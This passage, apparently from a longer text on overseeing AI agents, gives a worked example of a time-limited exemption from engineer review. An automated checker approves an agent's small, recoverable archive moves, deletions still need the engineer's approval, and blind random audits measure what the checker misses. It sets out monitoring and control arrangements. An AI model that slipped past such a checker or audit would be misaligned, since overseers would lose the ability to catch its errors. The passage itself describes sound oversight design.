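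For example, the company might decide that the engineer no longer has to review moves of fewer than 100 accounts to a recoverable archive. The exemption could last six months and end sooner if the checker, its policy, the agent or the agent's tasks change. Deletions would still need the engineer's approval. The engineer could also review a random tenth of the exempt moves without seeing the checker's verdict, which would reveal some of its misses and keep the engineer in practice. When the exemption ends, full review resumes until someone authorises a new one, so the company has to keep enough engineering time available for full review.
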